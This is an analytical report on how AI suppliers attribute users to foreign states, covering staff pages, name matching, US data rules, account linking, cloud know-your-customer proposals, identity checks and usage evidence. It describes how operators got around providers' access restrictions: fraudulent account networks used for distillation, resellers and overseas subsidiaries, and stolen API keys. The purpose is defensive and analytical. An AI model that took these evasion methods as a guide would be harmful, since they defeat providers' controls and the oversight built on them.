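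Alibaba says its products are for retail, logistics and business software and have no military connection. The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* reports that the company sued in June and won an injunction on 26 October. The injunction only blocks a rule that penalised Pentagon contractors for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba, which is still on the list. Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* reports that the judge wants to see the department's evidence before ruling on the listing itself. That evidence may show what the department means by an indirect affiliation with SASAC.

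## People and institutional ties

State contracts cover organisations, but individuals operate most accounts, and an engineer at a firm with no state customers may also hold a post at a military academy. Such a tie is informative when it currently obliges the person to work for the state. A supplier cannot infer that obligation from most of the personal facts it can easily learn, such as nationality.

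### Ties that carry a duty

Someone who holds a post in a state body works for the state, so the supplier only has to work out whether a given use is for the job or for personal reasons. The body's function also matters. A state-school teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot is a state-linked user, but few suppliers are looking for such users.

A joint appointment is harder to notice. Suppose a professor of computer vision in Singapore also spends two months a year at Harbin Institute of Technology, a Chinese university with close military ties. The professor's account has a Singapore email address, and the Singapore university has no foreign owner. But the second post probably requires supervising students or publishing results in Harbin, and the professor may use the same account for that work. Other joint appointments are honorary and involve little more than an annual lecture, so the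 duties matter more than the title.

In a secondment, an employer temporarily lends an employee to another organisation. If a defence ministry lends an engineer to a software firm for a year, the engineer gets a desk and an email address at the firm, but the ministry still decides on the engineer's next promotion. The host may not know who the visitor's real employer is. Alex Joske, an Australian analyst, reported in 2018 that the Chinese army had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007, and that some had claimed to work at civilian institutes that did not exist.

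Writing a paper with military researchers is weaker evidence, because co-authors don't take orders from one another. It suggests that the author's results have reached a military laboratory at least once. Three recent papers with the same army unit on steering drones suggest a working relationship, while one medical paper with forty authors, one of them at a military hospital, is almost no evidence of one. The Pentagon's listing of WuXi AppTec rested partly on a similarly weak link to a military hospital.

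### Ties that carry little

Nearly all Chinese government employees are Chinese citizens, but so are more than a billion other people. A foreign passport therefore makes it less likely that a customer is a Chinese official, while a Chinese passport hardly makes it more likely. A customer with a foreign passport could still be a contractor, as the French agency behind the fake Congolese news sites was.

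Language is also a poor indicator of state ties. Singaporeans write Simplified Chinese too, and many people in Kazakhstan and Ukraine grew up speaking Russian. Birthplace can make a state's targets look like its agents, since most of the overseas dissidents whom Chinese security bureaus watch were born in China.

Membership of the Chinese Communist Party is weak evidence of a state link because the party has about 100 million members, many of whom joined to help an ordinary career. A post held long ago is also weak evidence. Most men in South Korea, Finland and Singapore have served in the armed forces because the law required it, so a search for military service would flag most male founders in Singapore. A past post is more informative if the person left recently, did specialised work or still serves in the reserve.

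### Staff pages, papers, patents and university lists

Staff pages are the best public source for current posts, and they sometimes mention a second appointment. But universities are slow to update them and can delete them. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that tracks Chinese universities, found that some Chinese government and university pages disappeared after it cited them in 2019. *The 2025 expansion* states that ASPI kept the dead links because some were the last public evidence of facts such as a university's security clearance. Investigators should save copies of useful staff pages.

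Papers list each author's institution and often the funder, but may appear a year or more after the work. Patents can be stronger evidence because they name both the inventors and the organisation applying for the rights. If a customer is the inventor and an army institute is the applicant, the institute probably owns the result. Patent evidence also arrives late, because China normally publishes applications 18 months after filing.

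A university affiliation is hard to interpret without information about what the university does. ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker* has 186 entries, including civilian universities, police academies, army institutions and state defence conglomerates. It rates the risk of most institutions from "low" to "very high", based on factors such as the number of defence laboratories, work with the arms industry and the agency that supervises the university. East China Normal University is rated "low", Peking University "high" and Harbin Institute of Technology "very high".

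Peking University also teaches literature and law, so its rating is weak evidence about any particular graduate. Defence work is widespread in Chinese universities. The original project found nearly 200 defence laboratories, and 400 research fields that the government had designated as defence-related, across nearly 100 civilian universities, according to The Strategist's *China's military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities*. A supplier that treated attendance at any of them as suspicious would flag a large share of China's engineers. Some ratings reflect things other than weapons research. ASPI rated Shanghai University "high" partly for its links to China's maritime territorial claims.

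ASPI warns that the tracker is "not a tool for profiling individuals" and is incomplete. It covers 12 defence conglomerates but not their subsidiaries, which may number in the thousands, or private suppliers. It is more useful for identifying a laboratory than for judging a whole university. In November 2026, for example, ASPI added a computer vision laboratory at Northwestern Polytechnical University to that university's list of major defence laboratories. A current member of that laboratory merits closer scrutiny than a historian at the same university.

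### Common names

To use any of these sources, a supplier has to match names in them to names on accounts. Nearly 300,000 people in China are called Zhang Wei, written with the same two characters. Even more share the Latin spelling, because names with different characters and tones can be spelled the same way.

Suppose a supplier has 200,000 customers with Chinese names, and one in ten researchers on a defence university's staff page uses the service. If the supplier searches its customer list for each researcher's name, it can expect an average of 0.1 correct matches per researcher. The number of false matches depends on how common the name is.

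| How common the name is | Customers who share it by chance | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (perhaps Zhang Wei) | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 5% |
| 1 in 2 million | 0.1 | 50% |

Even for the rarest of these names, a matching customer has at most a 50% chance of being the researcher. For Zhang Wei, the supplier would have to investigate about a thousand matching customers to find one researcher.

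Other details help a great deal. Suppose the researcher works on radar in Xi'an, and one in 200 of the other Zhang Weis also works on radar. That leaves five false matches, so about one match in six is correct. If one in 50 of the other Zhang Weis in radar also had a link to Xi'an, about nine in ten matches would be correct. But radar engineers cluster in cities with radar institutes. If the proportion with a link to Xi'an is one in five, only half the matches are correct. Multiplying the two proportions as if they were independent makes a match look much more reliable than it is.

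Name matching also misses people. Sergey may be spelled Sergei, a researcher from Hong Kong may use a Cantonese spelling, and many Chinese professionals abroad go by an English first name. Anyone who wants to hide can sign up under another name. Matching therefore works best on careless or honest users. An identifier such as a work email address is much more useful than a name.

### The "covered person" rule

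The US Justice Department's data security rule, 28 CFR Part 202, already applies to some people because of their jobs. It limits who may receive Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk, such as health records on more than 10,000 people. The rule's text, *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), names six countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Since April 2025, the rule has banned some transactions that give these governments or "covered persons" access to the data, and allowed others only with security measures.

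A foreign company is covered if it is based in one of the six countries or organised under its laws, or if covered owners hold at least 50 percent of it. A foreign individual is covered if they live mainly in one of these countries, or if they work for one of their governments or for a covered company as an employee or contractor. The department can also designate anyone it finds to be acting for one of these countries. If the consultant in Bamako had built the surveillance platform for Iran's intelligence ministry, the contractor clause would have covered the consultant, which no ownership test could do.

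Citizenship alone does not make anyone a covered person under the Justice Department's rule. A Russian citizen living in the European Union is not covered unless a job or a designation makes them a covered person. The Treasury's rule on American investment abroad, by contrast, counts citizens and permanent residents of a country of concern wherever they live, unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents, as CustomsMobile's *Person of a country of concern* sets out. A Chinese citizen who works for a bank in Auckland would fall under the Treasury's definition but not the Justice Department's.

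The employment category is much too broad to test for state links, since it includes a French cashier in a Paris shop owned by a Shanghai clothing company. The useful part for attribution is the narrower clause about the government's own employees and contractors.

People can also easily fall outside the rule. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of answers to common questions, explains that covered individuals lose that status while they are in the United States and regain it when they leave, unless the department has designated them by name. Arranging a visit to get around the rule could still be a violation. Companies don't have to judge whether a government influences or controls a customer, and generally don't have to check the customer's staff. A data seller dealing with a Singapore firm would not need to find out whether one of the firm's engineers was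 on loan from a Chinese ministry. But if that engineer signed the contract, the transaction would be covered. The Treasury similarly warns against contracts that a blocked person signs for somebody else.

The employment clause does not cover former staff, so a person's status under it ends with the job. Elsewhere, for a different reason, the rule gives extra protection to data about people who left US government service within the past two years. A supplier could use a similar cut-off when deciding how long a former post should count.

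The rule applies to AI services when personal data could pass through them. In one of its examples, a company based in a country of concern has an American subsidiary, which trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The sale to the parent is prohibited if the subsidiary knows, or should know, that users could get the chatbot to reproduce the data. Using a chatbot does not otherwise count as access to its training data, so the rule doesn't generally stop an American supplier from selling subscriptions to covered persons. There seems to be no public case of the department enforcing the rule against an AI supplier. *Data Left on the Cutting Room Floor*, a December 2026 summary in National Law Review, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations but mentions no cases.

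### Accounts closed after passport checks

Anthropic's eligibility rule depends on where a user is and who controls the company, but users have reported losing their accounts after showing a passport from a country Anthropic doesn't serve. *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*, an October 2026 article in the Russian news outlet The Insider, described a Russian citizen who lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and relied on Claude for work. Anthropic suspended the account immediately after the user verified their identity with a Russian passport, and two days after charging for another month. Russians living in Armenia and elsewhere told similar stories. Another user who lost an account appeared to be in Russia, where Anthropic's policy already rules out service.

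These reports don't show a ban on particular passports. Some users passed verification with Russian driving licences, according to UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts*, and some holders of Chinese passports kept their accounts. EconoTimes describes a user whom Anthropic approved on 31 October but shut out after a second check on 12 November. Citizenship doesn't easily explain that reversal, since it hadn't changed.

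Anthropic asks for documents after suspicious activity as well as in spot checks, so it may already have had doubts about some of these accounts. People who complain online may also not mention a trip home or using a VPN. Still, nationality could be one factor among several. Only Anthropic has the data to settle this, which it could do by comparing closure rates for users in the same country who have similar connection records but different passports.

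### The discrimination objection

Critics argue that nationality tests cast suspicion on a whole ethnic group because of a few of its members, and harm many innocent people. Their main evidence is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) describes two of its best-known failures. The case against the scientist Gang Chen collapsed after 371 days, and a court acquitted Anming Hu after prosecutors failed to show that Hu had misled NASA, the US space agency.

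Samson also reports that the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States each year rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021. Some of the rise came before 2018, and the pandemic and better jobs in China probably contributed, so the figures don't measure how many people the programme drove away. The failed prosecutions are better evidence, because in those cases investigators mistook ordinary academic ties for disloyalty.

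In January 2026, House lawmakers dropped an attempt to revive the China Initiative after 82 groups objected. Some lawyers believe it has returned without the name. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reported claims by immigration lawyers and activists that the Trump administration had stepped up its targeting of Chinese researchers. NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* quoted Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, as saying that most of the investigations had not led to charges. Researchers can still lose a job or a visa because of an investigation.

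The Taiwanese news site UDN's *美重啟中國計畫？* describes four Chinese researchers whom the US government convicted and removed from the country. Two had mislabelled shipments of common laboratory materials. Another case involved a wheat fungus that a prosecutor called a potential weapon of agricultural terrorism, though plant scientists said the strain was already widespread in the United States. Michael German, a former FBI agent, said the government had turned customs violations into national security cases. Prosecutors and agriculture officials maintain that strict enforcement protects American farming. The four broke the law, so their cases differ from Chen's and Hu's, but their convictions are not evidence that any of them worked for the Chinese state.

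Some ties are real, as defenders of personnel checks can point out. In 2026 Eileen Wang, a former mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government. But that offence consists of working under a foreign government's direction, so the case rested on what Wang did, and a check on foreign nationals would have been poorly suited to finding a Californian mayor.

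The best answer to the objection is to count a tie only alongside evidence about the task. The professor with a second post in Harbin may use a chatbot to mark essays in Singapore or to write software for a military laboratory, and only the latter use is for the Chinese state. This standard can be hard to apply because a supplier usually sees the task only after the service has begun, and some tasks, such as translation, look the same whoever benefits. For those tasks, a strong tie may be the best evidence available. It seems reasonable for a supplier to ask a customer about the work because of a current military post, but not because of nationality or birthplace.

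Even this rule would mainly affect Chinese citizens when the concern is China, because they hold most of the posts at Chinese universities. It is easier to defend than a passport rule because people can explain or leave a post but can't change where they were born. That advantage disappears if the supplier doesn't tell them what it found. A customer who knows why the supplier closed their account can reply that the job ended in 2019, or that the Zhang Wei on the staff page is someone else. The user in New Zealand reported getting no explanation.

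## Accounts, payments and access routes

A supplier needs a reliable name to match a customer against a staff page, but for many accounts it has only an email address and a means of payment. Commenters on a planned American rule reported that cloud companies normally required those two details and that practice varied beyond them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). Other firms in the access chain may hold better records, but most of them have no say in who may use the model.

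### What each party sees

The contents of these records vary with the contract and the product, but the usual pattern looks like this.

| Party | Usually sees | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, selling directly | Email, payment details, network address, device, times of use, prompts and answers | Who receives the answers; who is behind a relay |
| Developer, selling through a cloud platform | Sometimes little more than total use | The account, the payer and the prompts |
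| Cloud platform | Account, bills, number and type of chips, how the chips connect | What a customer runs on rented machines; the customer's own customers |
| Reseller | Its customers' logins and payments, and often their requests | Whether those customers gave true details |
| Payment firm | Name on the card or bank account, amount, seller | Who uses the service, and for what |
| Data centre | Tenants, equipment, electricity use, volume of traffic | The tenants' customers |

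Cloud platforms know much more about how much computing a customer uses than about what the customer uses it for. Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that platforms bill by the chip-hour and know how a customer's chips connect to one another. This gives platforms only a hint of whether the customer is training a model or just running one, because both can take a lot of chips. Some platforms also sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing the customer's data.

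Suppose a contractor in Accra pays a reseller in Lisbon by card, and the reseller sends the contractor's requests to a Claude model through its own cloud account. The reseller and the card company both have the contractor's name on file. Anthropic, which decides who may use Claude, has neither company's files, and the cloud platform knows only the reseller. The card company has no reason to care about Anthropic's rules. The reseller could check the contractor, but it earns money from every customer it accepts.

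Police with a court order have the same problem. An order served on the cloud platform produces the reseller's name, and BIS complained that foreign resellers might not track who their customers are.

In July 2026, Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese companies including Ant Financial had accessed Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud platforms. This access reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by stepping up its detection.

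### Linking accounts

A supplier can learn more from sparse records by comparing them. In account linking, the supplier treats each account as a node, or point, in a network and draws an edge between two nodes when the accounts share something, such as a payment card, a network address, a device or a pattern of use over time.

The supplier then has to decide how much weight to give each link between two accounts, which depends mostly on how many accounts share the detail that links them. Four accounts that use the same card make six pairs, and all four probably belong to one person, family or firm. If 4,000 accounts use the same university's network address, they make almost 8 million pairs, nearly all of them pairs of strangers.

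Overlapping activity is evidence that two accounts are linked only if it exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose two accounts are each active for 72 minutes a day. If they are unrelated and used around the clock, they should both be active in only three or four of the same minutes. If they instead belong to two office workers in the same city, and the 72 minutes fall at random within the same eight working hours, the expected overlap rises to about 11 minutes. An overlap of 65 minutes, day after day, is hard to explain in either case, and one program is probably sending the requests for both accounts.

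Next, the supplier discards the weak edges and groups accounts that are still connected, directly or through other accounts, into clusters. Suppose accounts A and B share a card, B and C share a device, and C and D are active at the same unusual hours. All four are in one cluster, even though A and D have nothing in common.

If the supplier then identifies the person behind A, for instance because A signed up with a defence institute's email address, that identity becomes evidence about B, C and D, even if D had looked like an anonymous hobbyist. The evidence weakens with distance from A, though. If each edge has a 90 percent chance of joining accounts with the same operator, and the errors are independent, there is a 73 percent chance that D has the same operator as A. In a chain of ten accounts, the chance for the last one would be only 39 percent. Attribution is much more reliable in clusters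 with several edges between the same accounts than in chains.

Linking accounts also helps after a ban, because the supplier can spot a new account that uses a card from the old cluster. It can clear people of suspicion too: if forty accounts start and stop together and one belongs to a school with a computer room, the shared timing probably has an innocent explanation.

Linking accounts by internet connection can fail in a shared office, where dozens of unrelated firms may share one connection. A multinational may send all its staff's traffic through one gateway and pay for every subscription with one card. A supplier can correctly infer from this that the accounts belong to the same company, but not that their users share a link to a state. If one user is an engineer on loan from a defence ministry, that is no evidence that an accountant in the Lyon branch is also state-linked.

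Attribution is hardest when a reseller has mixed customers. The reseller's software runs all the accounts, so they share cards, devices and timing, and linking them by these signals correctly identifies the reseller. The supplier makes a mistake if it then identifies one customer behind the cluster and attributes everything to that customer. If that customer sent 5 percent of the requests, the supplier has the wrong user for the other 95 percent. To avoid this, the supplier has to sort the individual requests, because the accounts no longer correspond to people.

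Linking accounts also misses operators who keep their accounts separate in every respect the supplier can observe. An operator who spreads accounts across suppliers is easier to catch if the suppliers share information, but Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

### The DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax accounts

In the best-known use of these methods, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to improve their own models. The companies allegedly generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account.

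Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company with high confidence. It relied on request metadata (the information that accompanies a request, other than its text), correlations between network addresses, and signs in the infrastructure that carried the traffic. In some cases, other firms in the industry had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic observed | What pointed to the company |
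|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of different types, using several access routes | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | A campaign still under way, which moved to a new Claude model within a day | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

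The DeepSeek case is the closest to textbook account linking. Shared payments and coordinated timing connected the accounts, and metadata then revealed the names of some users. Anthropic thought the users were splitting work across accounts to get more requests through and avoid detection.

Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used different types of account. If "hundreds" of accounts means fewer than a thousand, each sent more than 3,400 requests on average. The match with senior staff could be very strong or fairly weak evidence, depending on what the metadata contained. A staff member's username would be hard to explain away, while a time zone and a job title would fit thousands of people.

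Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before the company had released the model it was training, so it could compare the traffic with what happened afterwards. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that the user wanted the most capable model available, but weaker evidence that the user was MiniMax, because many heavy users switch on release day. The attribution to MiniMax has to rest mostly on the metadata and infrastructure.

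Anthropic didn't publish the network addresses, the payment records or any sample of the metadata, and it didn't specify which fields the metadata included. It didn't name the firms that corroborated its findings or the campaigns they had seen. It also didn't explain how it separated the three companies' requests from those of other customers, although it reported that one reseller network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed this traffic with unrelated requests.

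Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the signs Anthropic looks for would help the next operator avoid them. But nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how often the method identifies the wrong company. Anthropic also competes with all three companies, and argued in the same announcement that the campaigns strengthened the case for chip export restrictions, which it had long supported.

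Even if all three attributions are right, they connect the campaigns to companies, not to the Chinese state. Anthropic warned that foreign developers could pass what they extracted to military and intelligence services, but offered no evidence that any official had ordered these campaigns or received the results. Its later accusation against operators linked to Alibaba also lacked such evidence. Linking accounts can show who operates them, but connecting those operators to the state requires the evidence about control, money and people discussed earlier.

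### Know-your-customer proposals for cloud computing

Account linking starts from the information customers happen to reveal, while know-your-customer rules would require suppliers to ask customers who they are. Banks have had to identify their customers and report suspicious activity for decades, and most know-your-customer proposals for cloud computing adapt the banking rules.

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. They proposed a threshold based on total arithmetic operations, which a provider can work out from its billing records, and suggested starting at about the number used to train models like GPT-4. A common estimate for training GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and an Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ per second. A customer would therefore need at least 5.6 million chip-hours to reach the threshold,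 for example 8,000 chips for 29 days.

Above the threshold, the provider would record the customer's directors and everyone who holds at least 25 percent of it or has substantial control. It would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing power was for, and report customers with certain warning signs to the government. Egan and Heim suggest these signs could include unclear funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, and senior managers who currently hold posts at research institutes there. These checks are much better suited to finding state links than an ownership test because they also cover control, money and people.

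The threshold is the weak point for attribution. Egan and Heim wanted to catch developers of the most powerful models and deliberately left out smaller users. Neither the consultant in Bamako nor the provincial governments' contractor would have come close to 5.6 million chip-hours. Large customers could also divide a project into pieces below the threshold, as bank customers did when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim expect providers to notice when several customers are really one, so providers would have to link accounts anyway.

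Checks on cloud customers are useful partly because the provider can act on what it finds. Heim and Egan told the government in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a provider can measure the computing power each customer uses and cut off access at any stage. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) went further and argued that providers of computing power should have legal obligations in AI regulation generally.

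The rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers, unless the companies won an exemption by showing good practices against abuse. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that the companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers, IP addresses and the identities of beneficial owners. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the company would also have reported the size and dates of the training run and the customer's security practices.

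A beneficial owner is someone who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and may not be the beneficiary. In the Mali case, the beneficial owner would have been the consultant, not the intelligence agency.

According to JD Supra, the draft would have required American companies to deal only with foreign resellers that ran equivalent checks, and to hand over a reseller's procedures within ten days if BIS asked. In the Accra example, the Lisbon reseller would have had to verify the contractor's identity, but not whom the contractor worked for.

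BIS took comments until 29 April 2024 and planned to issue a final rule that year, but none came. AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reports on training runs, though not the 2021 order behind the identity checks. In spring 2026 cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology.

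The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, lets exporters apply to sell chips like the H200 to customers in China. The exporter must list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and any elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. It must also describe to BIS how the recipient checks its customers. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that military users won't get access and that models trained on the chips won't go to anyone undisclosed without permission.

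This is unusual because it gives the government the names of end users. But the data centre that wants the chips supplies the names, and they are the users it intends to serve as of the exporter's application. The list includes only the data centre's direct customers, so a listed software company's own clients don't appear. BIS expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes for each application, which can hardly include the time a data centre would need to check its users properly. The November 2026 remote access rule brings similar checks to data centres outside China.

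### Costs and critics

Banking is also the critics' favourite example. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* cites an estimate that American bank reporting cost $59 billion in a single year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 IRS investigations, or about one for every 100,000 reports. The comparison is a little unfair, because other agencies also use the reports, and Egan and Heim cite a lower cost of $40.7 billion for 2022. Still, an AI supplier that faces penalties for missing a risky customer has a strong incentive to report every doubtful one, and officials would have to read those reports.

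The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include large cloud companies, opposed the 2024 draft. Voci (2024), writing for the Chamber, argued that the checks depended on malicious users telling the truth about themselves. State hackers often break into legitimate accounts, so they would appear to be the Americans whose accounts they had stolen. Voci also warned that small providers would have to set up compliance teams, that the checks might conflict with European privacy law, and that customers might move to foreign providers, which generally don't verify identity. The Chamber's members would have paid for the checks, but the point about stolen accounts is hard to answer. No check on the keys' owners would have caught the French-speaking hacktivist who used stolen keys to access Claude.

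Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could strengthen American dominance. They also note that cloud companies would have had to rely on what customers told them about matters like safety testing.

Supporters reply that providers already collect much of this information, and that verifying a customer's identity doesn't involve reading the customer's data. Their best example is Shenzhen University, which Issues in Science and Technology describes as linked to the Chinese government. It used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through AWS, which became public only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Officials might have learned of this sooner if providers had been required to verify customers. But the university listed the purchase in a public document, and it's less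 clear that the checks would identify a buyer who was trying to hide.

### Identity checks by AI companies

AI developers have started their own checks without waiting for a law. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a requirement that organisations be verified before using its most advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Anthropic followed in April 2026, when TechRadar reported that some users were worried about what would happen to their data.

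Anthropic may ask any user for an identity document and a selfie, and organisations must also provide their legal name, address and registration number, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to share them unless the law requires it. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes broader business checks, which may include tax and company registers and questions about what the organisation does or how it intends to use the service.

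Neither company requires customers to name their own clients. The software firm from the first section could verify its name, registration and director's passport while building a system for an interior ministry. The consultant in Bamako could presumably have passed verification with a genuine passport.

The checks are more useful against networks of accounts. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. If Anthropic had applied that rule to every account in the February case, the operators would have needed documents from about 24,000 people. Renting or borrowing identities on that scale is expensive and hard to conceal. A shared document is also much stronger evidence that accounts are linked than a shared network address, since each document is supposed to belong to only one person. However, OpenAI requires verification only for certain products, and customers who fail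 keep their existing access.

Verification also burdens honest customers. OpenAI doesn't allow staff to override a result or explain a particular decision, so a small firm with an outdated registry entry may never learn why it failed. The Cato Institute predicts that such checks will "filter for candor, more so than criminality", which seems right for a consultant with a real passport and an undisclosed client. Cato does accept the checks for partners who get early access to the most capable systems, where there are few customers and the supplier can ask each one detailed questions.

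A supplier could add a question to its form asking on whose behalf the customer will use the service. Some customers would lie, but their answers would be on record. If a customer answered "retail clients only" and the supplier found that this was false, it could close the account without having to prove a link to any state.

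## What the service is used for

What people do with an AI service is the most direct evidence of whom they use it for. For example, a customer who claims to work only for retail clients may upload a police report. Some of this evidence comes from usage patterns: the hours when an account is active, the number of requests, the language, how often the same request recurs and the mix of tasks. A supplier could tabulate these patterns without quoting anything the customer wrote. The rest is content, meaning the prompts themselves, uploaded documents, clients' names and drafts of official reports.

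### Hours, language and volume

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a few accounts that drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The senders posed as employees of a Hong Kong consulting firm. But they wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China but not in Hong Kong, and mostly kept mainland business hours, so OpenAI concluded that they were probably in the mainland. The script is the better clue, because Hong Kong, Taiwan and Perth all keep the same time as Beijing. Holidays would distinguish these places better than business hours do, because mainland offices usually close for the first week of October and make up some of the time by working at a weekend.

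None of this identified an employer. The emails flattered their targets and offered vague, well-paid work. Some intelligence services approach recruits this way, but so do pushy recruitment firms. OpenAI said the accounts showed only a possible intention to recruit for an adversary.

OpenAI was just as cautious about a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose methods overlapped with a hacking campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. It banned the accounts without attributing them to a state. Many were active in narrow time windows, and each kept to one kind of task, such as adapting browser extensions, which is decent evidence that one team ran them and divided up the work. The language and hours were consistent with North Korean hackers, but also with South Koreans, who share the language and time zone and are about twice as numerous.

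A high volume of use can suggest institutional work. One China-based operation had Claude turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into briefings in a fixed format, and Anthropic took the volume as a sign of bureaucratic activity. But a media-monitoring agency working for a car maker might produce the same volume. Anthropic needed the content of the briefings to judge, with medium confidence, that the operator was a contractor with government clients. Some of the briefings recommended enforcement measures that only a state could take.

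A low volume of use is also informative. The users behind OpenAI's 2025 cases appeared to be linked to Chinese government entities, but OpenAI thought they were individuals using ChatGPT, not institutions adopting it. A state gains less when an official uses a chatbot without telling the ministry than when a whole department relies on one.

The mix of tasks matters because single requests are often ordinary. A Russian user who called themselves a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, any of which an ordinary importer might need. The requests had to be read together to show that someone was routing European goods to Russia through other countries. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and tries to judge behaviour over time instead of by single prompts.

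Patterns like these mostly help a supplier decide which accounts belong together, as shared cards and devices do. To find out whom the accounts serve, the supplier usually has to look at the content.

### Names in the text

Content sometimes identifies the beneficiary directly. The user behind the Emirati influence operation had given Claude a master instruction file that named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. In a Chinese operation that compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan exiles and Falun Gong members, one user disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

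Some of the most revealing content came from people who did not know that Anthropic could see it. When Moonshot relayed its customers' requests to Claude, one customer submitted surveillance records of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside army facilities, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic thought the customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. DeepSeek also relayed requests from an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Defence Ministry, and from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police.

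These users had no reason to mislead Anthropic, because they thought they were using a Chinese company's model.

How much to believe a document depends partly on who it was written for. The Moscow procurement manager drafted emails that hid the real buyers from foreign suppliers, and told one supplier that some German-made sensors were for civilian biomedical work. The manager's briefings to their director described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The briefings deserve more weight because the manager needed to deceive the suppliers but had much less reason to deceive the director. But the content named government or defence customers for only some of the orders, and Anthropic could not confirm who the others were for.

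### The user linked to Chinese police

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became prime minister. The plan was to spread negative comments about her, send politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, stir up anger about living costs and American tariffs, and accuse her of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign with nearly the same themes, which had apparently gone ahead with other tools.

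According to the status report, the campaign had launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtag and found it on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, next to memes about the far right and American tariffs. Hardly anybody had seen the memes, and the most viewed one on Pixiv had 108 views.

Other prompts matched public traces. The user described a website, the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents. In 2024, OpenAI had exposed a site with that phrase as its logo and linked it to Spamouflage, a propaganda network that Meta attributes to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user also described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. In 2023, Voice of America's Chinese service had reported a rumour that he had died.

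The hashtag is much stronger evidence against a hoax than the website and the obituary, which a hoaxer could have read about. The user set out the campaign's themes before the posts appeared and then named a hashtag that almost nobody had seen, so the user almost certainly knew the campaign from the inside. A police officer, a civilian clerk or a contractor who wrote the reports could have had that knowledge, and OpenAI's description of the user as an individual "associated with Chinese law enforcement" could fit any of them.

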